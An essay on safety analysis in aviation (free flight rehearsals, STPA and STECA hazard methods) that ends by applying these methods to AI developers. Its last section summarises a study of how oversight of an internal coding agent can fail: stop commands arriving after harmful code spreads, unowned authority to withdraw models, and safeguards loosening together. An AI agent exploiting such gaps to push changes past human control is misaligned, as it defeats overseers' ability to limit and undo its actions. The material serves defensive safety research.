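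Suppose two aircraft are converging at the same altitude, which is an anomaly. If the crews have already agreed who will turn, there is no exception, and a controller who intervenes could make matters worse. If one crew is busy with an engine fire and hasn't answered the other's calls, the controller needs to act, even though the aircraft are in the same positions. A computer can calculate their distance and closing speed, but those figures don't show whether the crews are coping.

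This is why Dekker and Woods expect an alarm with any fixed threshold to sound too early or too late. If designers set the threshold cautiously, the alarm will often sound while the crews still have the situation under control, and the warnings won't reflect what controllers know about the traffic. A less cautious threshold produces fewer unnecessary warnings, but controllers then have to take over when a conflict is already going badly. Designers can trade one kind of mistake for the other, but they can't eliminate both while the alarm measures only the traffic.

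A threshold also divides the work too sharply, because the controller does nothing before the alarm and everything after it. Drawing on research into other kinds of automation, Dekker and Woods propose software that would continuously report how hard it was becoming to keep the aircraft apart. The controller could query the software and look into the difficulty before deciding whether to take over. The rehearsals also showed that, in one situation, controllers found it easier to tell aircraft in general which airspace to avoid than to tell each one where to go. The future system would therefore need a way to announce that a block of airspace was closed, and designers could write down that requirement long before choosing the equipment.

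### How much a rehearsal can prove

Free flight did not yet exist, so researchers could not judge a simulator by how closely it resembled the real system, as they often do. Dekker and Woods argue that a test of an envisioned system is credible when its problems represent difficulties the future system would face and the people solving them have real expertise. By this standard, experienced controllers working through a well-chosen emergency with a radar picture on paper could provide better evidence than students watching routine traffic in an impressive simulator.

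The National Research Council's *Airspace System Integration* (1998), the free-flight chapter of a larger report, gave the method qualified support. It recommended scenario walkthroughs with controllers and pilots alongside computer models and simulations with human participants. It also noted that simulator data on rare but catastrophic conflicts was difficult and slow to collect. Rehearsals can avoid this delay by starting with such a conflict.

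The first half of the validity argument is convincing, because aircraft will lose their radios under any set of rules. The second half is weaker, because the controllers had gained their expertise in the existing system, and Woods and Dekker themselves warned a year later that new technology changes what counts as expertise. People who have spent 14 years actively keeping aircraft apart may find it unusually hard to just watch. Controllers trained from the start to supervise might be more comfortable doing so, or might have developed routines that nobody in the room had thought of.

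The double bind is largely about running out of time, but the session couldn't measure how late was too late, because the participants had no strict time limit and the radar picture didn't move. It did show that they expected late intervention to be difficult. Dekker and Woods also didn't describe a comparison session in which a similar group handled the same failure under the existing rules. A silent aircraft at an unknown altitude is awkward in any system, although today's controllers are already directing the surrounding traffic when the failure happens.

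A single session can expose a gap in a plan. Six experienced people with the proposed rules in front of them couldn't agree on what a controller should do about a silent aircraft, a question the planners needed to answer. The session can't show how often such incidents would occur or how many would end with aircraft too close together. Dekker and Woods go beyond their evidence when they claim that neither training nor experience could remove the dilemma.

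### Pilots who coped, controllers who struggled

Other researchers supplied the moving traffic and time pressure that the rehearsal lacked. Endsley, Mogford and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness*, tested ten controllers from the Jacksonville control centre at realistic radar workstations. Each controller worked under four arrangements:

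- current procedures;
- direct routes, with permission needed for any deviation;
- direct routes, with pilots announcing deviations as they made them;
- direct routes, with pilots deviating unannounced.

The researchers froze the simulation at four random moments in each run, blanked the screen, and asked the controllers to mark the aircraft on a map and answer questions about them. Controllers located fewer aircraft when pilots could deviate at will than under current procedures. They were less likely to know which sector an aircraft would enter next in all three free-flight arrangements. They also rated their workload higher on a standard NASA questionnaire after free-flight runs, although ratings taken every five minutes during the runs did not differ significantly.

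Aircraft came closer together than the rules allowed in 13 instances across 80 runs. Seven of these happened when pilots deviated unannounced, and six in the other three arrangements combined. The difference is worrying but not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.080). The controllers rated their own performance about the same throughout, while the supervisors watching them gave lower ratings when pilots could deviate at will. Researchers who rehearse future incidents should therefore consider that practitioners may not notice their own work getting worse.

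The ten controllers had only a few hours' practice with each arrangement and no new equipment. Some were already adapting by asking pilots about their intentions as they entered the sector. In a follow-up study, *Situation Awareness in Air Traffic Control*, Endsley, Sollenberger and colleagues (2000) gave another ten controllers a small text window listing each manoeuvring aircraft's target altitude, heading or speed. The controllers became much better at telling which aircraft were following their advice. Their mental workload rose, probably because they had more information to monitor, but the researchers concluded that controllers could work with this form of free flight.

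The most favourable results came from cockpit studies. The Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory (NLR), with NASA and the Dutch aviation authority, studied a version of free flight with no ground control of separation. *Free Flight with Airborne Separation Assurance* (Hoekstra, 2002) describes the cockpit system, which projected each aircraft's current course and speed five minutes ahead, warned the crew if another aircraft would come too close, and recommended a manoeuvre. One of the two basic rules prohibited pilots from beginning a manoeuvre that would create a new conflict within those five minutes.

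Sheppard reported for FlightGlobal that eight crews each flew 18 sorties of 20 minutes in traffic up to three times as dense as the European average. NLR raised the rate of conflicts a further threefold to make the task harder. The project leader had expected a dramatic rise in workload, but in the last half-day of the trials, pilots rated their mental effort at an average of 27 on a 150-point scale, the same as for cruising under normal air traffic control. The first crew to emerge from the densest traffic called it a fine system but asked what would happen if it got busy.

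Hoekstra explains that each crew only has to look after its own aircraft, while a controller has to watch a whole sector. Every aircraft that enters the airspace also brings two potential controllers. In computer simulations, 16 aircraft converging on a single point all passed one another without breaking the separation rules, even though the researchers did not let them climb or descend. When NLR disabled the conflict detection on one aircraft, the other aircraft in the conflict moved out of the way.

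These results conflict less than they first appear to, because the researchers were asking different questions. NLR mainly asked whether pilots could keep their aircraft apart, and gave them new displays for the purpose. The American researchers asked whether a controller could still step in when the pilots failed, and in the 1997 tests the controllers had only existing equipment. The emergencies differed too. NLR increased the number of ordinary conflicts between aircraft whose crews could see each other on their displays, while Dekker and Woods chose a failure that took information away from everyone. An aircraft with broken conflict detection can still broadcast its position, but if its altitude reporting fails, other crews also lose information they need to avoid it.

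NLR's work with controllers supports this explanation. Its second set of trials mixed aircraft that had the new equipment with aircraft that still relied on ground control. When both kinds shared airspace freely, pilots tended to report their lowest workload and controllers their highest, though the pilots' result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Hoekstra remarks that the problem seemed to move back and forth between pilots and controllers. *Free Flight and the Air Traffic Controller* (Hilburn and Pekela, 1999) reports four more experiments from the same laboratory. Controllers' workload depended more on the amount of traffic than on whether it was flying freely, which counts against the more pessimistic American findings. But controllers had trouble monitoring the free-flying aircraft, and the researchers thought this might be a fundamental obstacle.

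RTCA's plan combined self-separating pilots with controllers who would remain responsible for safety and act as a backup. The Dutch trials are good evidence that pilots could do their part under the conditions tested, but little evidence that controllers could intervene successfully if the pilots failed. Hoekstra also acknowledges that the safety of free flight was hard to determine while so many technical questions remained open. Pilots in the trials judged it about as safe as normal air traffic control at existing traffic levels, but their ratings measure confidence rather than accident risk.

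### What became of free flight

Free flight was never fully implemented. In the United States, the FAA's Free Flight Phase 1 programme mainly gave controllers and traffic managers better planning software. NASA continued to study self-separation and ran a pair of coordinated simulations. In one, pilots separated themselves, and in the other, controllers handled the same traffic with advanced ground tools. Where the researchers could compare the two approaches, they found no substantial difference in performance or in how acceptable people found them. Poor simulator results therefore don't explain why airlines never got the authority they had asked for.

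In *Envisaging the Future Air Traffic Management System*, Neal, Flach and colleagues (2011) used an abstraction hierarchy to work out how a 2005 proposal from the International Civil Aviation Organization might change people's roles. But in a dissertation on airspace design, Sunil (2019) still described air traffic control as a centralised system that depended heavily on human controllers. Airlines did gain some of the freedom they wanted. In much of Europe, they can now plan direct routes through "free route airspace", while controllers on the ground keep the aircraft apart.

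This is close to what the National Research Council panel advised, although the panel was too cautious about routes. It thought they should come from a fixed set to keep traffic predictable. The panel also expected controllers to get software that would warn them of conflicts 10 to 20 minutes ahead.

The history doesn't show which side was right about free flight. Controllers never took on the job that Dekker and Woods rehearsed, so nobody knows how often they would have faced the double bind. NLR's results are also untested in service, because airline crews never took over separation in busy airspace. The cost of new equipment, the difficulty of mixing old and new aircraft, and disputes over responsibility could each have delayed free flight even if the concept was sound.

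Controllers who direct traffic themselves also use software that predicts conflicts, so the problem of when an alarm should sound remained. *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016), published by the FAA, evaluated how reliable those alerts needed to be.

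## Deriving safety constraints from an early concept

The practitioners who rehearsed free flight for Dekker and Woods couldn't agree on when a controller should take over from the crews, and the proposed rules didn't settle it. An analyst can also look for gaps like this by working through the *concept of operations*, an early document that describes what a planned system will do, who will do each task, and who will have the authority to make each decision. This analysis produces safety constraints while the design is still easy to change.

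*Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) cites an estimate that engineers make 70 to 80% of the decisions affecting safety during the concept stage. The estimate comes from the American defence community in 1984 and is more a judgement than a measurement. Engineers who leave safety until later can often only add spare equipment or widen margins. Yet the usual hazard analysis tools encourage this delay because they need information that a concept of operations doesn't contain.

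### What the older methods need

An analyst doing a *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) lists a system's components, writes down the ways each can fail, such as a valve that sticks open or a radio that goes dead, and traces the effect of each failure on the rest of the system. Many teams then score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and deal with the highest scores first. A planned system has no parts list, so the analyst can list functions instead, such as "report altitude", but will mostly learn only that losing an important function would cause harm.

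A *fault tree* runs in the opposite direction. The analyst writes one unwanted event at the top, such as a controller losing contact with an aircraft, and puts its possible causes underneath. An AND joins causes that must all occur, and an OR joins causes that are each sufficient. In a simple tree, the controller loses contact if both of the aircraft's radios fail or if its power supply fails. If each radio fails on one flight in 1,000 and the two failures are independent, both will fail on one flight in a million. The top event is easy to write for a system that exists only as a sketch, but the branches are harder because the analyst must already know the causes.

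Chemical engineers developed the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A team divides a plant into sections called nodes, such as the pipe between a pump and a reactor, and states what the designers intend each node to do, for example carry ten litres of cooling water a second. The team combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with flow, pressure or temperature, then discusses what could cause each deviation and what would follow. HAZOP normally requires detailed drawings, but it probably adapts best of the three methods to a sketch, because a team could apply the guide words to a planned message and consider "no clearance" or "late clearance". The team would still have to know what the message is for and who should receive it.

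At the concept stage, engineers usually do a *preliminary hazard analysis*, a worksheet of hazards, causes and effects with a risk rating that combines likelihood and worst-case severity. They can do this from an early concept, but the entries tend to be too general to use. In an analysis for a new air traffic system, Fleming and Leveson found one entry that listed "Human error" as a cause and another that listed a design flaw, a coding error or a problem with the operating system. They argue that hardware, software or people cause every hazard, so entries like these don't help a designer decide what to change.

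### Accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, thinks the deeper fault in the older methods is that their users mostly look for things that break. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists the assumptions behind studying a system one part at a time. Each part must operate independently and behave the same alone as in the whole system. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect effects, and an analyst must be able to examine interactions two at a time. Leveson and Thomas accept that these assumptions were close enough to true for older electromechanical equipment, but argue that they fail for systems full of software.

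One example concerns an airliner's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had valves and fans to carry smoke away from the cabin, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them, so the valves couldn't move. An analyst who multiplied the chance of a battery fault by the chance of a stuck valve would have got a reassuringly small number and missed that the first could cause the second.

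In other accidents, every part does what its specification requires. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most likely because its software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the descent engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface. The leg sensors meant to detect touchdown also produced a signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this behaviour, but nobody had put it in the software requirements.

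Leveson's alternative is the *Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes* (STAMP), in which accidents happen because nothing adequately enforces a safety constraint. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organisation, sends *control actions* to the process it controls and receives *feedback* about the result. It chooses its actions using a *process model*, which describes the present state, the desired state and the ways to get from one to the other. Psychologists call a human controller's process model a mental model. In software, the process model may be only a few variables.

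*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out the conditions for control that Leveson uses. A controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. The lander's software had the right goal and could affect the engines, but its feedback was misleading, so its model wrongly indicated that the spacecraft was on the ground.

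An example in the handbook from the University of Graz shows how this changes the remedy. Pilots kept breaking the brake pedals in a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. The cause was missing feedback. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator didn't show this movement, so pilots pressed harder and longer than necessary. An engineer looking for a weak component would have fitted stronger pedals.

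STAMP can fit almost any accident in hindsight, since even a snapped cable counts as inadequate control if someone could have inspected it. Explaining past accidents is therefore weak evidence for the model. The better test is whether analysts who use it find hazards that others miss, and find them before anyone gets hurt.

### STPA in four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis that Leveson and her colleagues built on STAMP. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA for AI systems and describes its four steps.

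The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. In Fleming and Leveson's work on air traffic, the loss is a death or a destroyed aircraft. The hazards include two aircraft coming closer than the minimum separation, an aircraft going out of control, and a crew flying a working aircraft into the ground. The analyst then reverses each hazard to get a safety constraint. Aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart en route, remain within the speeds and positions the manufacturer designed them for, and keep clear of terrain.

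The analyst also has to draw a boundary around what the designers can influence. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a company repairing a roof, which can put fences along that roof's edges but not along the neighbour's.

Engineers next draw the control structure, with the greatest authority at the top, control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. For air traffic, the diagram might show a regulator above the control centre, the control centre above the crews, and the crews above their aircraft.

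The analyst then takes each control action in turn and looks for ways it could be unsafe. STPA has four categories, which the table applies to an invented case in which a controller tells a crew to return to its planned path:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given, or not followed | An aircraft drifts toward other traffic and the controller says nothing |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The controller sends the aircraft back to a path that another aircraft is crossing |
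| Given too early, too late or out of order | The instruction arrives after the gap in the traffic has closed |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The crew ends its turn before the aircraft is clear |

A complete entry names the controller, the action, how that action is unsafe, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. The circumstances matter most, because an instruction such as "return to your path" is safe in most situations.

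The last step is to work out *loss scenarios*, the reasons a controller might give an unsafe instruction or fail to give a necessary one. Feedback may be missing or late, the controller's process model may be wrong, or the procedure for choosing an action may be faulty. The handbook describes a Navy pilot who, during a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The software was designed to make this substitution, but apparently nobody involved knew. The pilot's process model was wrong about what the trigger would do. An analyst who found this scenario in advance could have written a constraint that the software must never replace a dummy with a live missile.

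### Turning a document into control loops

Fleming and Leveson considered STPA more useful once development has produced more of a design to analyse. Three years later, Leveson and Thomas wrote that analysts could start it during early concept work. These views differ less than they seem to. An analyst can begin STPA with a very rough control structure, but somebody has to draw it first, and a concept of operations is mostly prose with many unstated assumptions.

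*Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015), a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised, introduced *Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* (STECA), a procedure for turning the prose into the diagram. The analyst goes through the document passage by passage and identifies the main source of action in each. The analyst then classifies that source as a controller, an actuator that carries out commands, a controlled process, or a sensor, notes what it does in that role, and must justify each choice in writing. Finally, the analyst joins the resulting small control loops into one control structure.

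There are then three checks to make:

- Each loop should be complete, so that every controller has suitable goals, can act on what it controls, and gets feedback about changes.
- Every safety constraint should have someone responsible for it, and no one's other goals should conflict with it.
- Where several controllers affect the same thing, their commands and their pictures of the situation should agree.

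### One sentence about staying on course

Fleming tried the procedure on Trajectory-Based Operations, a concept in the FAA's NextGen programme for modernising air traffic control. Each aircraft would follow an agreed path that specifies its position at each moment from departure gate to arrival gate, whereas the earlier free flight concept would have let crews change course en route. Automated tools would calculate the four-dimensional trajectories, and controllers would manage traffic by adjusting them.

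The 2011 concept of operations has a chapter on *conformance*, the degree to which an aircraft keeps to its trajectory. According to one sentence in it, both the aircraft and the ground monitor conformance against the agreed path. Fleming and Leveson classify the monitoring as a sensor, because it measures conformance and passes the result to a controller. With one sensor in the air and one on the ground, the analyst has to draw two control loops. In the airborne loop, the crew is the controller and the aircraft is the process it controls. The altimeter, the flight computer and the conformance monitor supply the feedback, and the crew's process model contains the aircraft's actual and intended positions.

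The analyst next looks at responsibilities. Controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart, so the separation constraint is already assigned to them. But the concept also makes them responsible for conformance, which means keeping each aircraft on its agreed trajectory. The two goals conflict if any action could satisfy conformance and still bring aircraft too close together. For example, if one aircraft has left its trajectory and another has strayed onto it, a controller who tells the first to return would be doing what the concept requires but steering the aircraft into danger.

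Feedback on conformance won't prevent this, because the monitors described in that sentence compare an aircraft only with its own path, not with other traffic. They also don't show why a crew has left the path, whether to go around a thunderstorm or by mistake. Fleming and Leveson therefore add two feedback requirements. Controllers or crews must receive information about losses of separation, and a crew that intends to leave its trajectory must tell the controller and explain why.

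The main constraint Fleming and Leveson derive is that controllers should not try to bring an aircraft back to its trajectory if that trajectory conflicts with another and new ones can't be generated within a set time or distance, with the numbers left to be determined. More specific constraints follow from this one. Separation must take precedence over conformance in every procedure, algorithm and display, and if separation and conformance alerts go off together, the separation alert must be more prominent. A designer could use the alert requirement years before choosing a screen, and could satisfy it with sound, light or something else.

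Two monitors also raise a question of coordination. Suppose the airborne monitor allows a deviation of one mile and the ground monitor allows two. A crew that is a mile and a half off course gets an alert, but its controller gets none. An analyst could prevent this with a constraint requiring both monitors to use the same limit or each to display the other's.

Fleming and Leveson give a larger example of poor coordination. The concept allowed controllers to negotiate trajectories with both crews and airline dispatchers, so an aircraft could receive approved trajectories from two sources. They preferred to change the control structure rather than write rules to keep the two negotiations consistent. In one version, the airline stops negotiating with controllers about flights under way or about to depart. In another, the airline and the crew never negotiate at the same time. Either is simpler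 than reconciling competing instructions in the air. Airlines might object, since they had campaigned for free flight to gain more say over their routes, and hazard analysis can't determine how much that freedom is worth.

### How much more the new methods find

The US government office planning NextGen had its own safety team, which published a preliminary hazard analysis of Trajectory-Based Operations in 2012. Fleming and Leveson put an entry from it next to one of theirs:

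| | Preliminary hazard analysis | STECA |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A controller makes a mistake while entering data to change a trajectory | A controller's command puts or keeps an aircraft on a trajectory that has a conflict |
| Cause | "Human error" | The controller is responsible for both conformance and separation, and the goals can conflict |
| Response | The pilot has to accept the change; conformance monitoring; separation by ground software; cockpit collision avoidance; a data check | Separation takes precedence; separation information reaches controllers or crews; its alert is more prominent; crews explain deviations |

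The most telling difference is how the two lists treat conformance monitoring. The government team counted it as a safeguard, while Fleming and Leveson found that pursuing conformance could create the hazard. Their entry also gives a designer something to build. But the older list includes a real safeguard that theirs lacks, the independent collision-avoidance unit in the cockpit.

This is a weak test of the two methods. STECA's inventors chose the example, and the two entries describe different mistakes. Fleming and Leveson report that STECA identified many more types of scenario but give no counts. They also compared it with a preliminary hazard analysis, the vaguest of the older methods. That is a fair choice, because engineers use it at the concept stage, but the comparison doesn't show how STECA would perform against a careful HAZOP or fault tree.

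In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas make a much stronger claim about STPA. They say that in all of the many evaluations comparing it with fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and similar methods, STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods found, along with many more, at much lower cost. Most of the additional scenarios involved software or had no failed component. In some evaluations, the analysts were not told about an accident that the system had already had, and only those using STPA found its cause.

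Hiding a known accident from the analysts is a good design because they can't work backward from the answer, and the accident gives an outside standard. But Leveson and Thomas don't say how many such trials there were, how many people took part or how many scenarios each method produced. For some evaluations, they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on STAMP and STPA. The number of scenarios matters because a team that lists 500 possible causes is more likely to include the right one than a team that lists 50, but someone has to review all 500. A convincing trial would give independent teams the same documents and the same amount of time. Reviewers would then judge which scenarios were credible without knowing which method had produced them.

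The methods find different things. Slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, divide scenarios into those that are unreliable but safe, those that are both unreliable and unsafe, and those that are unsafe even though everything is reliable. The slides assign FMEA to the first group, several methods including STPA to the second, and STPA alone to the third. This division helps explain why reliable equipment can still kill people, but it separates the methods too neatly. A HAZOP team looks for deviations from the design intent, and a flow can deviate because of a bad instruction as well as a broken pump. HAZOP can therefore find some of the scenarios that the slides assign to STPA alone.

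### Analysts, endpoints and priorities

Two competent analysts may draw different control structures from the same concept. In the conformance example, the analyst has to notice that "aircraft" covers both the crew and the machine they steer. If the conformance monitor could correct the course itself, it would be a controller as well as a sensor. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) tells newcomers that they need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. The warning is reasonable, but this need for training makes the results harder to separate from the analysts' skill.

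The written trail partly answers this objection, because a reviewer can find the sentence behind each control loop, read the justification and dispute it. Thomas has also tried to make the last step of STPA less dependent on inspiration. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a formal structure for scenarios, intended to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers find gaps. By 2024, he had been testing the new approach for eight years, including in nuclear power. FMEA and HAZOP also depend on who takes part, so the objection counts against STPA mainly when its advocates present it as a complete search.

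Analysts also find it hard to know when to stop. If a system has ten control actions, each of which can be unsafe in four ways, an analyst has a manageable 40 combinations to consider. But each is dangerous only in some circumstances. If six yes-or-no conditions could matter, such as whether the radio works or whether there is a storm, there are 2⁶ = 64 sets of circumstances and 2,560 combinations. Loss scenarios have no natural limit. A controller may give a bad instruction because a display was confusing, because the airline bought a cheap display, or because the regulator never required a better one.

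Formal rules can show that an analyst has covered every combination in the model, but not that the model includes everything important. Gaps are a particular concern early on, because a concept of operations is an unfinished description of the system. An analyst who leaves a hazard off the initial list won't look for ways it could occur. Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to keep refining the analysis as the design becomes more detailed, so it is never quite finished, though in practice teams often stop when the budget runs out.

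STPA doesn't rank its results by likelihood. A 2023 report from VTT, Finland's state-owned research centre, treats ranking as an extension to STPA, outside the four basic steps. Leveson leaves it out on principle, because calculating a probability requires treating failures as random events with a stable pattern, and she and Thomas deny that software and people behave this way. The Mars Polar Lander supports their view. Its false signal was expected behaviour when the legs unfolded, so describing it as an unlikely sensor fault would have been badly misleading.

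A team with hundreds of constraints still has to decide what to do first. It can rank them by the severity of the loss and, at the concept stage, also consider how easy they are to satisfy. The team can justify rewriting a paragraph so that separation takes precedence over conformance without estimating a probability. But if a constraint would require new equipment on every aircraft, airlines will reasonably want to know how often it would matter, and STPA doesn't provide that estimate.

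### Constraints nobody can enforce

A correct constraint may also be impossible to enforce. In Dekker and Woods's rehearsal, the silent aircraft still had to stay clear of other traffic, but the controller couldn't see its altitude or speak to its crew. The controller therefore lacked two of the conditions for control that Dobbe lists, the ability to observe the system and the ability to affect it.

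Designers sometimes enforce a constraint using indirect measurements, which can be unreliable even when the constraint is right. An aircraft's thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, must not deploy in flight. On many aircraft, software prevents this by checking for signs that the aircraft is on the ground, including weight on the wheels. When a Tupolev landed very gently in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, the switches that detect this weight didn't activate, so the software kept the reversers locked while the aircraft rolled along the runway. The pilots, expecting the reversers to deploy as usual, applied high engine power to stop sooner. Leveson and Thomas report that this accelerated the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

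Leveson's defenders can reply that the four conditions let an analyst discover such problems early. If the responsible controller can't observe a hazard or act on it, the analyst can add feedback, give the job to someone else or change the design so it no longer depends on that controller. Dobbe points out that engineers can also build a constraint into the physical design, and organisations can enforce one through rules and a culture in which people report problems. For example, planners could reserve a route in advance for any crew that loses its radio. This would work without communication, but only if the crew followed the route.

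A diagram can show that a feedback path exists without showing that the information will arrive in time. Fleming and Leveson's constraint on conflicting trajectories depends on how quickly the system can generate new ones, but they left that time blank. It affects how early the system must detect a conflict. Two airliners flying toward each other at 480 knots each close the gap by 16 nautical miles a minute. If the system detects the conflict when they are 21 miles apart, they will reach the 5-mile separation limit in one minute. If it takes 90 seconds to calculate new trajectories and get both crews to follow them, the system must detect the conflict at 29 miles or more. Planners can work this out before anyone has written the software, and if no planned sensor can give that much warning, they will have to change the concept.

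## Hazard analysis of AI developers

Fleming and Leveson could analyse an air traffic system that didn't exist yet because planners had written down how aircraft would behave in it and who would direct them. Nobody can write an equivalent description of an AI model before training it. But the company that will train it already has people who approve code, investigate alarms and decide when a model is ready for use. Since 2024, researchers have begun to apply Leveson's methods to those people and their procedures as well as to the model.

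An analyst who studies the organisation can write safety constraints that hold for any model, such as a rule that safeguards must match the abilities of the model in use. The analyst can also find hazards that no test of a model would show, such as an alarm that goes to a team with no authority to act on it.

### Hospitals, insulin pumps and image generators

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three less powerful AI systems in work first published in 2024. These were a Dutch program that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system for adjusting insulin doses automatically, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The researchers could talk to people who built or used such systems. For the insulin case, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months, and for the image generators she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

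The analysts could still follow the steps of STPA, but they couldn't always decide in advance what was controlling what. The sepsis alert is advice if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software is in effect controlling them. An accuracy test wouldn't detect this difference because its result would be the same in both cases.

Rismani and colleagues also found that losses can occur when developers retrain a model, or people find new uses for it, while the safeguards stay the same. Analysts of equipment with fixed abilities don't usually consider this cause. Another common cause was missing feedback between teams, because developers often train models on data that a different group collected earlier. None of the three cases involved an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to carry out tasks.

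### A developer assembled from public documents

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues later studied agents in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). They considered a coding agent working inside the company that developed it, where it might change the software the company uses to train, test and monitor its models. They defined loss of control in this setting as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. A company could reach that state without the agent intending anything.

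The team had no access to a real company's operations, so they modelled a generic company. They drew on the public safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which set out how each company will test for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it will apply. They also used the companies' reports on particular models, California's AI transparency law (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act.

The analysts looked for what could still go wrong at an imaginary developer that is fairly careful. The developer protects its models from theft, monitors its agents automatically, has people examine a minority of the suspicious cases, and normally requires human review before an agent's code is added to the shared codebase. Some agents run in *sandboxes*, restricted environments that limit what they can reach.

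The analysts decided against fault trees, HAZOP and FMEA, partly because a gradual loss of control may have no single event that sets it off. They used STECA, STPA and FRAM, a method that looks at how normal work varies.

### Powers without a named owner

STECA requires a concept of operations, and AI developers don't publish one. Carlucci and colleagues therefore wrote one from their sources and turned it into a control structure with 21 rows. Each row gives a controller, its action, the process it acts on and the feedback it receives, or records that one of these is absent. Of the 15 controllers, six are human roles, four are infrastructure, and five are AI systems that monitor, filter or review. A developer that upgrades its models may therefore change a third of its controllers as well as the models they control.

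The analysis produced about 50 points on which the concept was incomplete or inconsistent. The public sources were fairly detailed about everyday enforcement, where most of the open points concerned quantity, such as whether human reviewers could keep up with the volume of new code. They were much thinner on who sets the rules. Four control actions had no named owner at all:

| Action | What the sources do state |
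|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on which sensitive resources a model may use | A model's access can expand while it is in service |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and produce quarterly summaries | SB 53 requires this |
| Pause, restrict or reroute the use of a model | The developer has some ability to do so, for example by falling back on a weaker, trusted model |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |

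The sources also left out who writes the policies behind the access controls, the list of permitted commands, the automatic security tests and the sandboxes. Code reviewers judge one change at a time. If nobody is responsible for the policy as a whole, the developer could approve many small exceptions without anyone considering their combined effect.

Carlucci and colleagues also report an asymmetry in authority over deployment. They found that a senior safety officer may approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but they found no named counterpart with the power to narrow deployment. Another row in their table qualifies this finding, since it lists the same officer as able to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. It is still unclear who withdraws a model already in use when confidence in it drops. The controllers in Dekker and Woods's rehearsal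 had the authority to intervene but couldn't agree on when to use it, whereas here an outsider can't tell who has the authority. An engineer could close this gap with a constraint that one named role must always be able to withdraw a model and must receive the information needed to decide.

### A stop command that arrives too late

For STPA, the researchers simplified the company to three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. The first two direct the agent, which controls the codebase. Seven control actions connect them, and the published table lists 22 ways those actions could be unsafe.

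In one scenario, the safety team correctly orders the shutdown of a running copy of the agent, and the command works, but the agent has already produced harmful code. The team may have seen the danger but had to wait for approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue. Automated systems may also have picked up the code and passed it on, in which case stopping the agent no longer removes the danger.

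Carlucci and colleagues derive the constraint that oversight must detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the agent can carry it out. Where it can't, the developer must slow the agent down or hold back its output. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent's code change takes 10 minutes to pass its checks and enter the codebase, while a warning about it takes 20 minutes to reach the safety team. Even if the team decides instantly, it will be 10 minutes late, and a faster shutdown button won't help. The developer could instead hold each change for 20 minutes plus the time the team needs to decide. This is the same kind of calculation as working out the warning distance for two converging airliners, and a developer could do it before training the next model.

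Stopping an agent at the first suspicion also carries risks. The command may interrupt an operation and corrupt files. After a few false alarms, colleagues may become less willing to obey the next stop order.

### Safeguards that loosen together

The *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, is used to study how trouble can develop when everyone is doing their job more or less normally. The analyst divides the work into functions, such as "integrate changes into the codebase", and records up to six things about each: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what it uses up, what regulates it and what time limits apply. One function's output often feeds or regulates another, and the analyst considers what would happen if several functions varied within their acceptable ranges at the same time.

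Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions. One of them, setting policies and permissions, regulates the developer's work, the agent's work, code review and monitoring. Over several months, staff might grant exceptions to the access rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but the same pressures to work faster and reduce false alarms drive them all, so the safeguards weaken together.

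Suppose a bad change has to get past three independent checks, each of which misses one bad change in ten. One bad change in 1,000 will get through all three. If each check loosens until it misses three in ten, 27 in 1,000 will get through. If the checks also come to miss the same changes, the figure could reach 300 in 1,000, even though each check misses only three times as many as it did at first.

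The study describes three other patterns. A new model can replace an old one overnight, while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one. People can gradually come to judge the agent's later work by the code, tests and documentation it wrote earlier. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation first may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

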